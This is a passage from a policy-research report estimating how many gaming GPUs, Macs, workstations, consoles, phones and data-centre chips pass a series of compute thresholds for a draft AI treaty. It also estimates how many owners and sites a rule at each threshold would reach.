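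Ultra chips are rarer. A consumer survey reported by MacDailyNews found that desktops made up 14 per cent of American Mac sales. If the share is similar worldwide, Apple sells about 3.4 million desktops a year. If one in ten of those is a Mac Studio and half of the Studios have an Ultra, Apple sells about 170,000 Ultras a year. That would mean about 0.8 million older Ultras in use and perhaps 50,000 M5 Ultras.

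### Ryzen AI Max and DGX Spark

AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips give laptops and small desktops up to 128 GB of unified memory. The top version has 40 graphics units, each performing 512 16-bit operations per cycle at up to 2.9 billion cycles per second. That totals 59 TFLOP/s, which puts it at Level 4. Versions with 32 units are at Level 5. PC makers shipped about 480 million computers of all kinds from January 2025 to September 2026. Assuming that one in a thousand had a Ryzen AI Max and that about 60% of those had the top version, about half a million are in use, 300,000 of them at Level 4.

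Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark, its 128 GB desktop, at one petaflop (1,000 TFLOP/s) with 4-bit numbers. Removing the doubling for sparsity and converting to 16 bits gives 125 TFLOP/s, which puts it at Level 3. If the chip has the same half-speed limit as Nvidia's gaming cards, its rated speed is 62.5 TFLOP/s, which puts it at Level 4. The central count assumes the Spark is like Nvidia's professional cards, which have no such limit, and places it at Level 3.

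Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte sell their own versions. Wccftech reported before the launch that partners would account for about 70 per cent of production. The count uses an assumed total of 100,000 machines across all brands, with a range of 50,000 to 300,000. High prices limit the market, and Nvidia raised the price of its own model from $3,999 to $4,699 because of the memory shortage (NVIDIA, *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026).

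Nvidia also makes the DGX Station, a much larger machine than the Spark. Futurum Group's *Are NVIDIA’s DGX Mini PCs the Start of Desktop-Class AI Supercomputers?* describes it as a high-end desktop built around the GB300, a data-centre chip. The GB300 is faster than an H100 and has more than 250 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so the DGX Station passes Level 1. The count includes an assumed 5,000 units in use.

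### AI PCs

The count uses each computer's built-in graphics processor rather than its neural processor, because manufacturers design neural processors to run finished models and ordinary training software does not use them. Benazir and Lin note that Apple's neural processor supports only small models. The choice matters for Copilot+ PCs, which Microsoft requires to have at least 16 GB of memory and a neural processor rated at 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second (TOPS) or more. Halving that minimum rating for 16-bit numbers gives 20 trillion operations per second, the Level 5 minimum.

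Graphics speeds range from less than 10 TFLOP/s in many Qualcomm laptops to more than 30 in some Intel ones, and Intel's fastest laptop chips of 2026 reach about 60. The count assumes that nine in ten Copilot+ laptops pass Level 6, a third pass Level 5, and one in 20 of those sold in 2026 passes Level 4.

The number of Copilot+ laptops is also an assumption, because IDC's *Historical*, a summary of the PC market, doesn't separate out AI PCs. It gives quarterly notebook shipments that add up to 204.9 million for 2025 and forecasts 181.3 million for 2026. If 10 per cent of the 2025 notebooks and 20 per cent of those from the first nine months of 2026 were Copilot+ PCs, about 48 million are in use. Halving both shares gives 24 million, while shares of 15 and 35 per cent give about 79 million.

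Many laptops with slower neural processors have similar graphics. If these laptops make up another quarter of the notebooks sold since January 2025, they add about 85 million machines, most of them at Level 6. The high estimate includes them, but the central estimate does not.

Fewer new machines are now adding to the count. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 20.1 per cent lower than a year earlier, as early buying and higher memory prices affected PCs as well as graphics boards. Mac shipments fell by only 11 per cent (Mendes 2026, *IDC*). IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease much before the end of 2027, and machines with 64 GB or more need the most memory.

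### Workstations

A workstation is a computer built for professional work such as engineering design or film effects. PCWorld's *Workstation GPUs* (2026) puts annual sales at about seven million. IDC's quarterly figures are higher, at 8.11 million for 2025, and it forecasts 8.24 million for 2026, including 5.14 million laptops.

Jon Peddie Research also tracks this market, but its free notices give only growth rates. Herrera's *Q1’26 workstation volume hits record level* reports 12 per cent growth over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while IDC's figures imply 21 per cent. *The workstation market softens in Q2’26*, also by Herrera, reports that shipments then fell by 16 per cent in one quarter.

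Few workstations have the expensive cards that the name suggests. Most are laptops, and even the laptop RTX 5090 has only 24 GB of graphics memory, so PCWorld's figure of 32 to 48 GB for workstations describes the upper end of the market. The RTX A6000, with 48 GB and 155 TFLOP/s, is at Level 3. The 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 is at Level 2 and sold for about $9,000 in March 2026, compared with $3,699 for an RTX 5090.

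Five years of sales at 7.6 million a year would leave 38 million workstations in use, about 14 million desktops and 24 million laptops. The next table shows how many would pass each level, based on assumed shares.

| Level | Share of desktop workstations | Share of laptop workstations | Workstations passing (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 7.1 |
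| 5 | 60% | 35% | 17 |
| 6 | 75% | 60% | 25 |

The low estimate is half of each result, and the high estimate is double, capped at the full 38 million. A breakdown of sales by card would improve the count more than a more accurate sales total would, because the totals are already fairly close. IDC and PCWorld differ by only about 15 per cent on annual sales, whereas the share of desktops with a Level 2 card could easily be 3 or 14 per cent.

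### Counting by memory alone

Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells with each amount of memory. AppleInsider reports that 16 GB is the most common size on Steam. A Mac's chip also limits how much memory it can have. The 2026 MacBook Air, for example, has at most 32 GB, according to the *Apple MacBook Air 13 (M5, 2026) Laptop Review* (2026), so almost all Macs with 64 GB or more must have Max or Ultra chips.

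Based on the Steam shares, about ten million Macs have Max chips. The assumption is that a quarter of these have at least 64 GB and one in 20 has 128 GB. For Ultras, the assumption is that all have at least 64 GB, 40 per cent have at least 128 GB, and 5 per cent of those sold since early 2025 have 512 GB. Including 200,000 Pro models with 64 GB, the totals are 3.5 million Macs with at least 64 GB, 0.8 million with at least 128 GB and 15,000 with 512 GB.

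For the other machines, we assume that 70 per cent of Ryzen AI Max computers have at least 64 GB of memory and half have 128 GB, that 2 per cent of Copilot+ laptops have at least 64 GB, and that 200,000 workstations have a card as large as the RTX PRO 6000.

A memory rule would need to define usable memory carefully. Benazir and Lin put the usable share of a Mac's memory at about 75 per cent, so a model could use about 48 GB on a 64 GB Mac. If the rule counted only that share, it would exclude every Mac with exactly 64 GB. If it counted all the main memory that any built-in graphics processor can reach, it would also include ordinary office and gaming PCs with 64 GB.

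The final table gives both counts in millions. Adding them to the gaming-processor totals would count some machines twice, because a gaming laptop can be a Copilot+ PC and Peddie's board shipments may include professional cards.

| Test | Macs | Ryzen AI Max | DGX Spark and Station | Copilot+ laptops | Workstations | Central total | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001–0.02 |
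| Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5–2 |
| Level 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2–8 |
| Level 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 4–20 |
| Level 5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 | 17 | 37 | 17–98 |
| Level 6 | 44 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 43 | 25 | 113 | 65–270 |
| At least 64 GB, any speed | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 2–12 |
| At least 128 GB, any speed | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4–3 |
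| At least 512 GB, any speed | 0.015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.005–0.05 |

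## How many consoles and phones pass each level?

About 104 million game consoles now in use pass Level 5, roughly the same as the number of gaming graphics processors that do. Almost no console owners can train a model on their consoles, because the makers control what software runs on them. No phones pass Level 5. About 450 million pass Level 6, though this estimate is much rougher.

### Consoles sold and consoles in use

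Sony and Nintendo publish their console sales, so this count needs less guesswork than the others. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Business Data & Sales* puts PlayStation 5 (PS5) sales at more than 100 million by 10 November 2026. Nintendo had sold 26.35 million Switch 2s by 30 September, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026). Microsoft publishes no sales figure for the Xbox Series X and Series S. *Xbox Series X|S Estimated At 38M Sales* (Gilbert, 2026) gives an estimate of 38 million for the two together, which Týden.cz's *Xbox Series X/S zaostává za konkurencí* (2026) credits to Daniel Ahmad of the research firm Niko Partners.

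Sony doesn't say how many of its consoles are the faster PS5 Pro, released in November 2024. In the United States the Pro made up about 13 per cent of PS5 sales in 2025, according to eTeknix's *PS5 Pro Accounts for 13% of U.S. PlayStation 5 Sales in 2025*. D'Angelo (2026) reports in *7% of PS5 Owners Have Purchased a PS Portal in the US* that the Pro made up 3 per cent of all PS5s sold there by the end of 2025, or about 860,000 consoles. If the rest of the world bought Pros at the same rate, 2.8 million were sold worldwide before 2026 and another million since.

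Other countries may well buy fewer Pros. In one October week in Japan, only 277 of the 16,008 PS5s sold were Pros, according to Punch Jump's *PS5 No. 2 in Japan Oct. 25 sales* (2026). But the research firm Ampere forecast 1.3 million Pro sales in the last weeks of 2024 (gamedevreports, in *Ampere Analysis*), and adding 13 per cent of Sony's PS5 shipments since then gives 4.6 million. Three million is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of two to five million.

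The split between the two Xbox models is also uncertain. According to eTeknix, 66 per cent of the Xbox Series consoles sold in the United States in 2025 had no disc drive. That group includes every Series S and one version of the Series X, so the Series S share must have been lower. The count uses an assumed Series S share of 60 per cent.

As with graphics cards, sales figures include units still in shops, which can be a large share of the total for a new product. Nintendo estimated that consumers had bought 15 million Switch 2s by late December 2025, when it had shipped about 17 million. Some older consoles have also broken. The count deducts 10 per cent for the PS5 and Xbox, and about 5 per cent for the newer Switch 2.

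| Console | In use (million) | Rated speed (TFLOP/s) | Shared memory (GB) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 Pro | 3 | 67 | 16 | 4 |
| Xbox Series X | 14 | 24.3 | 16 | 5 |
| PS5 | 87 | 20.6 | 16 | 5 |
| PS4 Pro | 7 | 8.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Xbox Series S | 20 | 8.0 | 10 | 6 |
| Switch 2, in its dock | 25 | 6.2 | 12 | 6 |

The PS5 and the Xboxes have no matrix units, so their ratings are 16-bit shader speeds, as they are for AMD's older cards. The PS5 has 36 graphics units, each performing 256 operations per cycle at up to 2.23 billion cycles per second, which gives 20.6 TFLOP/s.

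The PS5 Pro is harder to assign to a level. Sony advertises an 8-bit speed of 300 TOPS, and a specification leaked before the launch gave a 16-bit speed of 67 TFLOP/s. If each of its 60 graphics units works at the older rate of 256 operations per cycle, the 16-bit speed is only 33 TFLOP/s and the console drops to Level 5.

The Switch 2 figure assumes that its Nvidia chip has the same ratio of matrix speed to shader speed as Nvidia's gaming cards. In handheld mode, the chip runs at about half its docked clock speed, which would reduce the figure from 6.2 TFLOP/s to 3.4, so the console passes Level 6 only when docked. The original Switch, which has sold 157 million units, has 4 GB of memory and fails every level.

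The PS4 Pro is from the previous console generation. Ampere puts its total sales at 14.5 million, and the count assumes that half still work. Microsoft's Xbox One X, from 2017, would also pass Level 6, but the count excludes it for lack of a sales figure.

### One TFLOP/s and 87 million consoles

Consoles come in a few standard models, so the number that pass jumps each time the speed threshold falls below that of a popular model. The next table keeps the memory requirement at 8 GB and changes only the speed.

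| Minimum speed (TFLOP/s) | Consoles covered (million) | Model added |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | PS5 Pro |
| 21 | 17 | Xbox Series X |
| 20 | 104 | PS5 |
| 9 | 104 | none |
| 8 | 131 | Xbox Series S, PS4 Pro |
| 6 | 156 | Switch 2 |

Lowering the minimum from 21 to 20 TFLOP/s adds 87 million devices, but lowering it further to 9 adds none. The PS5 passes Level 5 by less than 3 per cent, and only at its highest clock speed of 2.23 GHz, which the console reduces when it nears its power limit. At 2.16 GHz it would fail. If a rule counted 32-bit speed, the PS5 would reach only about half the minimum.

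A legislator who chose 20 TFLOP/s because it was a round number could therefore unintentionally make a register of devices about 50% larger. Consoles would also count towards limits on collections of hardware. About 770 PS5s have the combined rated speed of 16 H100s, which is the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored hardware, and a retailer's warehouse can easily hold that many.

### Why a console can't train a model

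Sony's and Nintendo's consoles run only programs that the company has digitally signed. The companies sign games and video apps after reviewing them, but there is no training program for them to sign. PyTorch, which most developers use for training, has no version for a console's operating system, and buyers cannot install Linux or a graphics driver to run it.

Memory is also a limit. The 16 GB in a PS5 has to hold the operating system, the game and its images, and Sony leaves roughly 12.5 GB for the game. A Switch 2 game can use about 9 GB of the console's 12 GB.

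Microsoft is more permissive. For about $20, an owner can put an ordinary Xbox into a developer mode that accepts home-made programs. But that mode gives a game at most 5 GB of memory, which is below the minimum for Level 6, and the programmer would have to write the training software almost from scratch. Hobbyists have also used security flaws to run Linux on older PlayStations whose owners never installed the fixes. Nobody knows how many such consoles there are. Most people who follow the subject would be surprised if there were a million, which would be about 1 per cent of PS5s.

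These locks are a commercial choice. Sony once let owners of the PlayStation 3, released in 2006, install Linux. In 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, combined about 1,700 PlayStation 3s with a smaller number of graphics cards and servers to build a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster. It cost about $2 million, processed radar and satellite images, and reached around 500 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Five RTX 5090s now have about the same combined shader speed.

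Sony removed the Linux option in a software update in April 2010, and the Air Force kept its machines working by not installing the update. Sony also put a program on the PlayStation 3 that simulated protein folding for medical research, and more than 15 million people took part. So a maker can open or close tens of millions of consoles to outside computing with one update, without changing the hardware that a rule would measure.

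### Phones with enough memory

Phones outnumber every other class of device, but there is little public data on their memory. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) lists current models by memory but doesn't give the number of each. All the main iPhone 16 models and the iPhone 17 have 8 GB, the iPhone 17 Pro and most versions of Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra have 12 GB, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro has 16 GB.

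The estimate below starts from yearly shipments. The shipment figures up to 2024 come from *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The last two shipment figures and all the shares are assumptions. A "recent" neural processor here means one rated at 30 TOPS or more.

| Year of sale | Phones shipped (million) | Share with 8 GB or more | Share that also have a recent neural processor |
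|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,193 | 25% | 0% |
| 2023 | 1,142 | 32% | 6% |
| 2024 | 1,223 | 42% | 20% |
| 2025 | 1,220 | 50% | 30% |
| January to September 2026 | 850 | 50% | 40% |

Subtracting a tenth for phones no longer in use leaves about 2 billion with at least 8 GB of memory. About 0.9 billion of these also have a recent neural processor, though other plausible values for the assumed shares give estimates from 0.6 to 1.3 billion.

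### TOPS and training speed

Apple rates the neural processor in the iPhone 16 at 35 TOPS. Halving that for 16-bit numbers gives 17.5 trillion operations per second, more than three times the Level 6 minimum. This figure does not measure training speed. To run a finished model on a neural processor, software first converts it into a fixed series of steps, usually in 8-bit whole numbers, which the circuit repeats for each input. Training also requires gradients and very small changes to the weights, which need floating-point numbers. Phone makers' tools for neural processors support running models but generally not training them.

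As with laptops, the count is based on the graphics processor. Shen and colleagues put the iPhone 16's graphics processor at a little over 2 TFLOP/s and the fastest phone chip of 2024 at 4.95, both in 32-bit arithmetic. By those figures, no phone sold by 2024 reaches the Level 6 minimum of 5 TFLOP/s. But many Android graphics processors are twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip with a 32-bit speed of at least 2.5 TFLOP/s can pass. If 8 per cent of the phones sold since the start of 2023 have such a chip, about 300 million such phones are in use.

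Most iPhones do not pass because Apple's older graphics processors are little faster with 16-bit numbers. The iPhone 17 generation has the same matrix units as the M5 Macs, so it should reach 8 to 10 TFLOP/s. Apple sold about 226 million phones in 2024. If it sold as many in the year to September 2026 and two-thirds were iPhone 17s, that adds 150 million phones to the total that pass.

The central count at Level 6 is 450 million phones, with a range of 150 million to 600 million. A rule that counted neural processors instead would cover about 0.9 billion. A rule that covered any device with enough speed *or* enough memory would cover all 2 billion phones with 8 GB.

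### Heat, battery and shared memory

A phone runs at its rated speed only briefly. It has no fan, and its case can shed perhaps 3 to 5 watts for long periods without becoming unpleasant to hold. A chip at full load can draw two or three times as much, so the phone slows it down after a few minutes. At 5 watts, a typical 19 watt-hour battery lasts less than four hours. A longer training run needs a charger, and the combined heat from charging and computing wears out the battery.

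Training software also has to share memory with the operating system and other apps. Sood and Savelka conclude that only models in 16-bit form with about three billion parameters or fewer leave useful room in a device's 8 GB of memory, since the weights of a four-billion-parameter model take up 8.1 GB.

Within those limits a phone could do some useful fine-tuning. Sood and Savelka fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights take up 1.5 GB, by training adapters and a small added part that scores each possible answer. This raised its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short description, from 36 to 81 per cent. They did not time the training on a phone. The training set has 39,905 examples with four endings each. At 100 tokens per ending, one pass through it takes about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, and a phone sustaining 0.5 TFLOP/s, a tenth of the Level 6 minimum, would finish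 in about 21 hours. Training all the weights would need about 12 GB of memory by the 16-byte rule, more than most phones have.

### Could 60,000 phones train DeepSeek-V3?

Shen and colleagues argue that phones could end large companies' dominance of AI training. They put the combined computing power of phones sold from 2020 to 2024 at 9,278 EFLOP/s (one EFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s). They also calculate that 60,723 phones could match the 2,048 chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

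The second figure comes from one division. They take the H100's speed as 59.3 TFLOP/s and a good phone's as 2 TFLOP/s:

2,048 × 59.3 ÷ 2 = 60,723.

But 59.3 TFLOP/s is a 32-bit shader speed, and the H100's rated speed of 989.4 TFLOP/s is about 17 times as high. The phone's speed may also rise, but at most twofold on its shaders.

| Basis | Each H100 (TFLOP/s) | Each phone (TFLOP/s) | Phones needed |
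|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, 32-bit | 59.3 | 2 | 60,723 |
| 16-bit matrix speed, phone unchanged | 989.4 | 2 | 1.0 million |
| 16-bit, phone twice as fast | 989.4 | 4 | 0.5 million |
| Likely sustained speeds | 346 | 0.2 | 3.5 million |

The last row assumes that a phone sustains a tenth of its 32-bit speed and the data-centre chip reaches 35 per cent utilisation, roughly what DeepSeek achieved. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same matrix speed but slower links between chips. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which widens the gap further.

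The size of the training run gives an independent check. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's chips finished in under two months, while 60,723 phones running continuously at full speed would need more than ten months.

Training the model would be difficult even with a million phones because it doesn't fit on any one of them. Training takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory by the 16-byte rule. With 4 GB free on each phone, one copy would have to be spread over some 2,700 phones, which would exchange intermediate results over home internet connections for every batch of text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by describing the phones as working "ideally" in parallel and saying that current phone chips suit inference rather than training.

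The total of 9,278 EFLOP/s is closer to an upper bound than a lower one, although Shen and colleagues call their method a reliable lower bound. They multiply each brand's shipments by the average of a range of chip speeds, and for some brands that range covers only expensive models. They count all 222.9 million phones that Samsung sold in 2024 at about 3.4 TFLOP/s each, although most were cheap models with much slower chips. If one in six had a flagship chip and the others averaged 0.7 TFLOP/s, Samsung's contribution would fall from 758 to about 260 EFLOP/s. About a quarter of the five-year total also comes from phones sold in 2020 and 2021, many of which are no longer in use.

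Taken at face value, the combined 9,278 EFLOP/s of six billion phones equals 156 million H100s if each is counted at 59.3 TFLOP/s, but only 9.4 million at the H100's rated speed.

Their environmental argument is also weaker when the chips are compared on the same basis. They point out that a small device uses a few watts and a data-centre chip uses hundreds. But a million phones at 5 watts each would draw about 5 megawatts, compared with 1.4 megawatts for 2,048 H100s at 700 watts each. Cooling adds to the data centre's total, but not enough to bring it up to 5 megawatts.

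### Two totals for each level

The final table adds consoles and phones to the gaming processors, unified-memory computers and workstations already counted. The first total includes every device whose rated speed and memory pass the level. The second includes only those whose owners can now run training software on the graphics processor. All figures are in millions.

| Level | Consoles | Phones | All devices by rated speed | Low to high | Owner can run training software | Low to high |
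|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.001–0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001–0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9–3.6 | 1.9 | 0.9–3.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8–26 | 16 | 8–26 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 52 | 23–89 | 49 | 23–84 |
| 5 | 104 | 0 | 247 | 160–410 | 143 | 70–290 |
| 6 | 156 | 450 | 835 | 410–1,250 | 379 | 120–930 |

The two totals are the same down to Level 3 and almost the same at Level 4. At Level 5, two in five of the devices covered would be consoles that cannot run the software the rule was meant to control.

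At Level 6 the second total depends mostly on which phones are counted. It includes the 150 million iPhone 17s because Apple's MLX software runs on iPhones and can train adapters there, although the owner needs a Mac to install it. It leaves out Android phones, where PyTorch runs only on the main processor and software for training on the graphics processor is still experimental. The low value excludes all phones, and the high value includes all 450 million. The second total also counts every PC and Mac as able to train, which is generous to laptops with Qualcomm chips because PyTorch doesn't support their graphics processors.

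## How do devices, owners and sites multiply as the threshold falls?

Lowering the threshold from Level 1 to Level 4 raises the number of devices covered, including data-centre chips, from about 15 million to 83 million. The number of sites holding them grows much faster, from about 50,000 to 28 million, because nearly all Level 1 chips are in data centres and most Level 4 devices are in homes. A rule covering only sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents would apply to about 25,000 sites and still cover roughly nine-tenths of the computing power that a Level 4 rule would.

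### Adding the data centres

The class counts so far leave out the chips that companies buy for data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates sales of these chips from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives sales by model and quarter, which total 20.7 million chips from 2022 to late 2025. The table sorts these chips by their makers' specifications.

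| Highest level passed | Main models | Sold by late 2025 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 and B300; AMD MI300X | 7.7 |
| 2 | Amazon Trainium2; Google TPU v6e and v5p; Nvidia A100; Huawei Ascend | 8.1 |
| 3 | Google TPU v5e; Nvidia H20; Amazon Trainium1 | 4.9 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, has more memory than an H100 but only 15 per cent of its speed, so it falls to Level 3. AMD's MI300A has enough memory for Level 1 but is 1 per cent too slow.

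Nvidia's own statements support the estimate of its part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next, not counting sales to China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The split between generations differs from Nvidia's, but the totals are within about 3 per cent of each other.

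The list is a year old, and sales have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, including four million sold in the fourth quarter. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, companies would have bought another 19 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the total to about 40 million.

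The growth rate looks about right in a rough check against shipments of Google's custom chips, called TPUs. Google's supplier shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. That is about 25% of the 7.9 million H100-equivalents that the growth rate implies for all makers in that period, close to the TPUs' share of about 20% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

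Those TPUs average 2.5 H100-equivalents each, as do Nvidia's B200 and B300. If 85 per cent of the computing power sold after the list ends came from Level 1 chips of that size, and the rest from slower chips equal to about one H100 each, that adds about 7.5 million chips at Level 1 and three million at Level 2.

Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed rather than the 16-bit speed used for Levels 1 to 6. Using 8-bit speed makes little difference when comparing data-centre chips with each other, but it would double the score of a recent Nvidia gaming card.

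### The combined count

| Level | Data-centre chips (million) | Consumer devices (million) | Central total (million) | Low to high (million) | Combined speed (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.005 | 15 | 10–23 | 31 |
| 2 | 27 | 1.9 | 29 | 19–44 | 40 |
| 3 | 31 | 16 | 47 | 29–73 | 42 |
| 4 | 31 | 52 | 83 | 44–140 | 44 |
| 5 | 31 | 247 | 278 | 180–460 | 48 |
| 6 | 31 | 835 | 866 | 430–1,300 | 51 |

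"Consumer devices" includes workstations, many of which belong to companies. The range for data-centre chips is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives as typical for its estimates. Epoch's count includes chips that have gone out of use but omits smaller makers and Nvidia's cheaper data-centre cards, so these errors partly cancel. The consumer total still counts some professional cards twice.

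The last column counts each consumer device at its level's minimum speed, so it understates what these devices contribute. Even so, the lower levels add little computing power. Between Level 3 and Level 6, the number of devices grows eighteenfold, while their combined speed grows by about a fifth. Doubling the speed assumed for consumer devices would raise that increase to about 40 per cent.

The next table gives the growth at each step, and the product that adds the most devices.

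| Step | New total ÷ old total | Consumer devices only | Largest addition | Devices it adds (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 380 | Amazon's Trainium2 | at least 2.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.6 | 8.4 | High-end gaming cards, such as the RTX 5080 | 11 together |
| 3 to 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | RTX 5070 | 7 |
| 4 to 5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | PlayStation 5 | 87 |
| 5 to 6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | iPhone 17 | 150 |

The Trainium2 figure is one of the weaker ones because Epoch is less confident in its estimates for Amazon than for any other maker. The RTX 5070 figure is based on the card's August share of Steam PCs, raised in the same proportion as the rest of the Level 4 desktop count.

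Data-centre chips outnumber consumer devices down to Level 3. At Level 4 there are more consumer devices than data-centre chips, and by Level 5 there are eight times as many. The largest jump in the combined total comes at Level 5, and it depends heavily on the PlayStation 5, which only just meets the threshold. If the console missed it, the total would grow 2.3-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

### A few companies own most of the top level

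Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and that all Chinese companies combined own just over 5 per cent. A regulator could therefore reach the owners of most Level 1 chips by contacting five companies.

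The rest would take far more work to trace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of chips to an "Other" group, which contains everyone outside the largest cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese buyers. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's total and roughly a third of China's.

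A list of owners would also miss many of the organisations that train models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives median estimates for those two, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI division that add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. About 16 million were probably in operation then, fewer than had been delivered, because new chips take time to install. The five leading developers therefore used less than two-fifths of the working total, much of it in buildings they did not own.

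### From devices to households

For consumer devices, the basic conversion is

owners = devices ÷ average devices per owner.

Adding up the owners in each class counts some people more than once, since a person may own both a gaming PC and a PlayStation. These repeat counts must be subtracted from the total. Because two owners may share a home, converting owners to households also requires dividing by the average number of owners per owning household.

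Level 4 is the most useful level to work through, since it is where consumer devices become the majority.

| Class | Devices (million) | In homes (million) | Devices per owner | Owners (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming processors | 39 | 30 | 1.15 | 26.1 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Workstations | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Macs and other unified-memory computers | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
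| **Total** | **51.7** | **35.4** | | **31.5** |

The device totals come from the earlier counts, but the home shares and devices per owner are assumptions. Steam accounts for about 25 million of the gaming processors. Some of those are in internet cafés, but homes also contain cards that never run Steam, including unused spares. The estimate of 30 million allows for both. An average of 1.15 devices per owner means about one owner in seven has a second card or gaming PC that meets the threshold.

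If a third of PlayStation 5 Pro owners also have a Level 4 gaming PC, one million people own both. Another half a million might own a gaming PC and either a workstation or a powerful laptop. Subtracting both groups from the device count leaves 30 million owners. At an average of 1.1 owners per home that has any, they live in about 27 million households. Applying the same proportions to the low and high device counts gives a range of 12 to 47 million households.

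A Level 4 rule would cover about twice as many consumer devices as households. Most of the difference comes from devices outside homes rather than from people who own several.

### Companies, universities, cafés and rental services

The other 16.3 million consumer devices at Level 4 belong mostly to organisations or are still in shops and warehouses. There is little data on how many each type of holder has, so all the figures in the next table are assumptions, chosen to add up to that total.

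| Holder | Devices (million) | Average per site | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and studios | 7.5 | 10 | 750,000 |
| Internet cafés | 3.0 | 40 | 75,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 2.0 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Shops and warehouses | 2.0 | 40 | 50,000 |
| Rental services and AI start-ups | 1.5 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Former cryptocurrency mines | 0.3 | 100 | 3,000 |

There are about 900,000 of these sites, 3 per cent as many as the households, but they hold nearly a third of the consumer devices. Most are ordinary businesses, such as an architect's office with ten workstations. Rental services need separate treatment because people other than the owners use their hardware. One site with 300 gaming cards might serve hundreds of customers in a month, but a count of owners would include only the service.

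Cryptocurrency mines matter less at this level than people tend to think, but lowering the threshold to Level 5 would include many more of their cards.

### Every device, or only large collections?

A site is one address where people keep devices. Under a rule covering every device above a level, each household or office with a qualifying card is a site. The next table gives the estimated number of sites under that rule. Its last column is for a collection rule and gives the number of devices at the level's minimum speed that would put one site over 16 H100-equivalents, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored hardware.

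| Level | Sites with at least one device (million) | Low to high (million) | Devices needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03–0.1 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3–1.3 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 4–13 | 159 |
| 4 | 28 | 12–48 | 317 |
| 5 | 135 | 90–220 | 792 |
| 6 | 450 | 220–670 | 3,165 |

The figures for levels other than Level 4 are rougher. They assume similar home shares and numbers of devices per owner, but subtract more for overlap at the lowest thresholds. At Level 5, about 30 million people probably own both a console and a gaming PC that meet the threshold. At Level 6, most of the devices are phones. The estimate assigns each phone to its owner's home, but the phone may spend the day elsewhere, so an address is a poor unit for a rule at that level.

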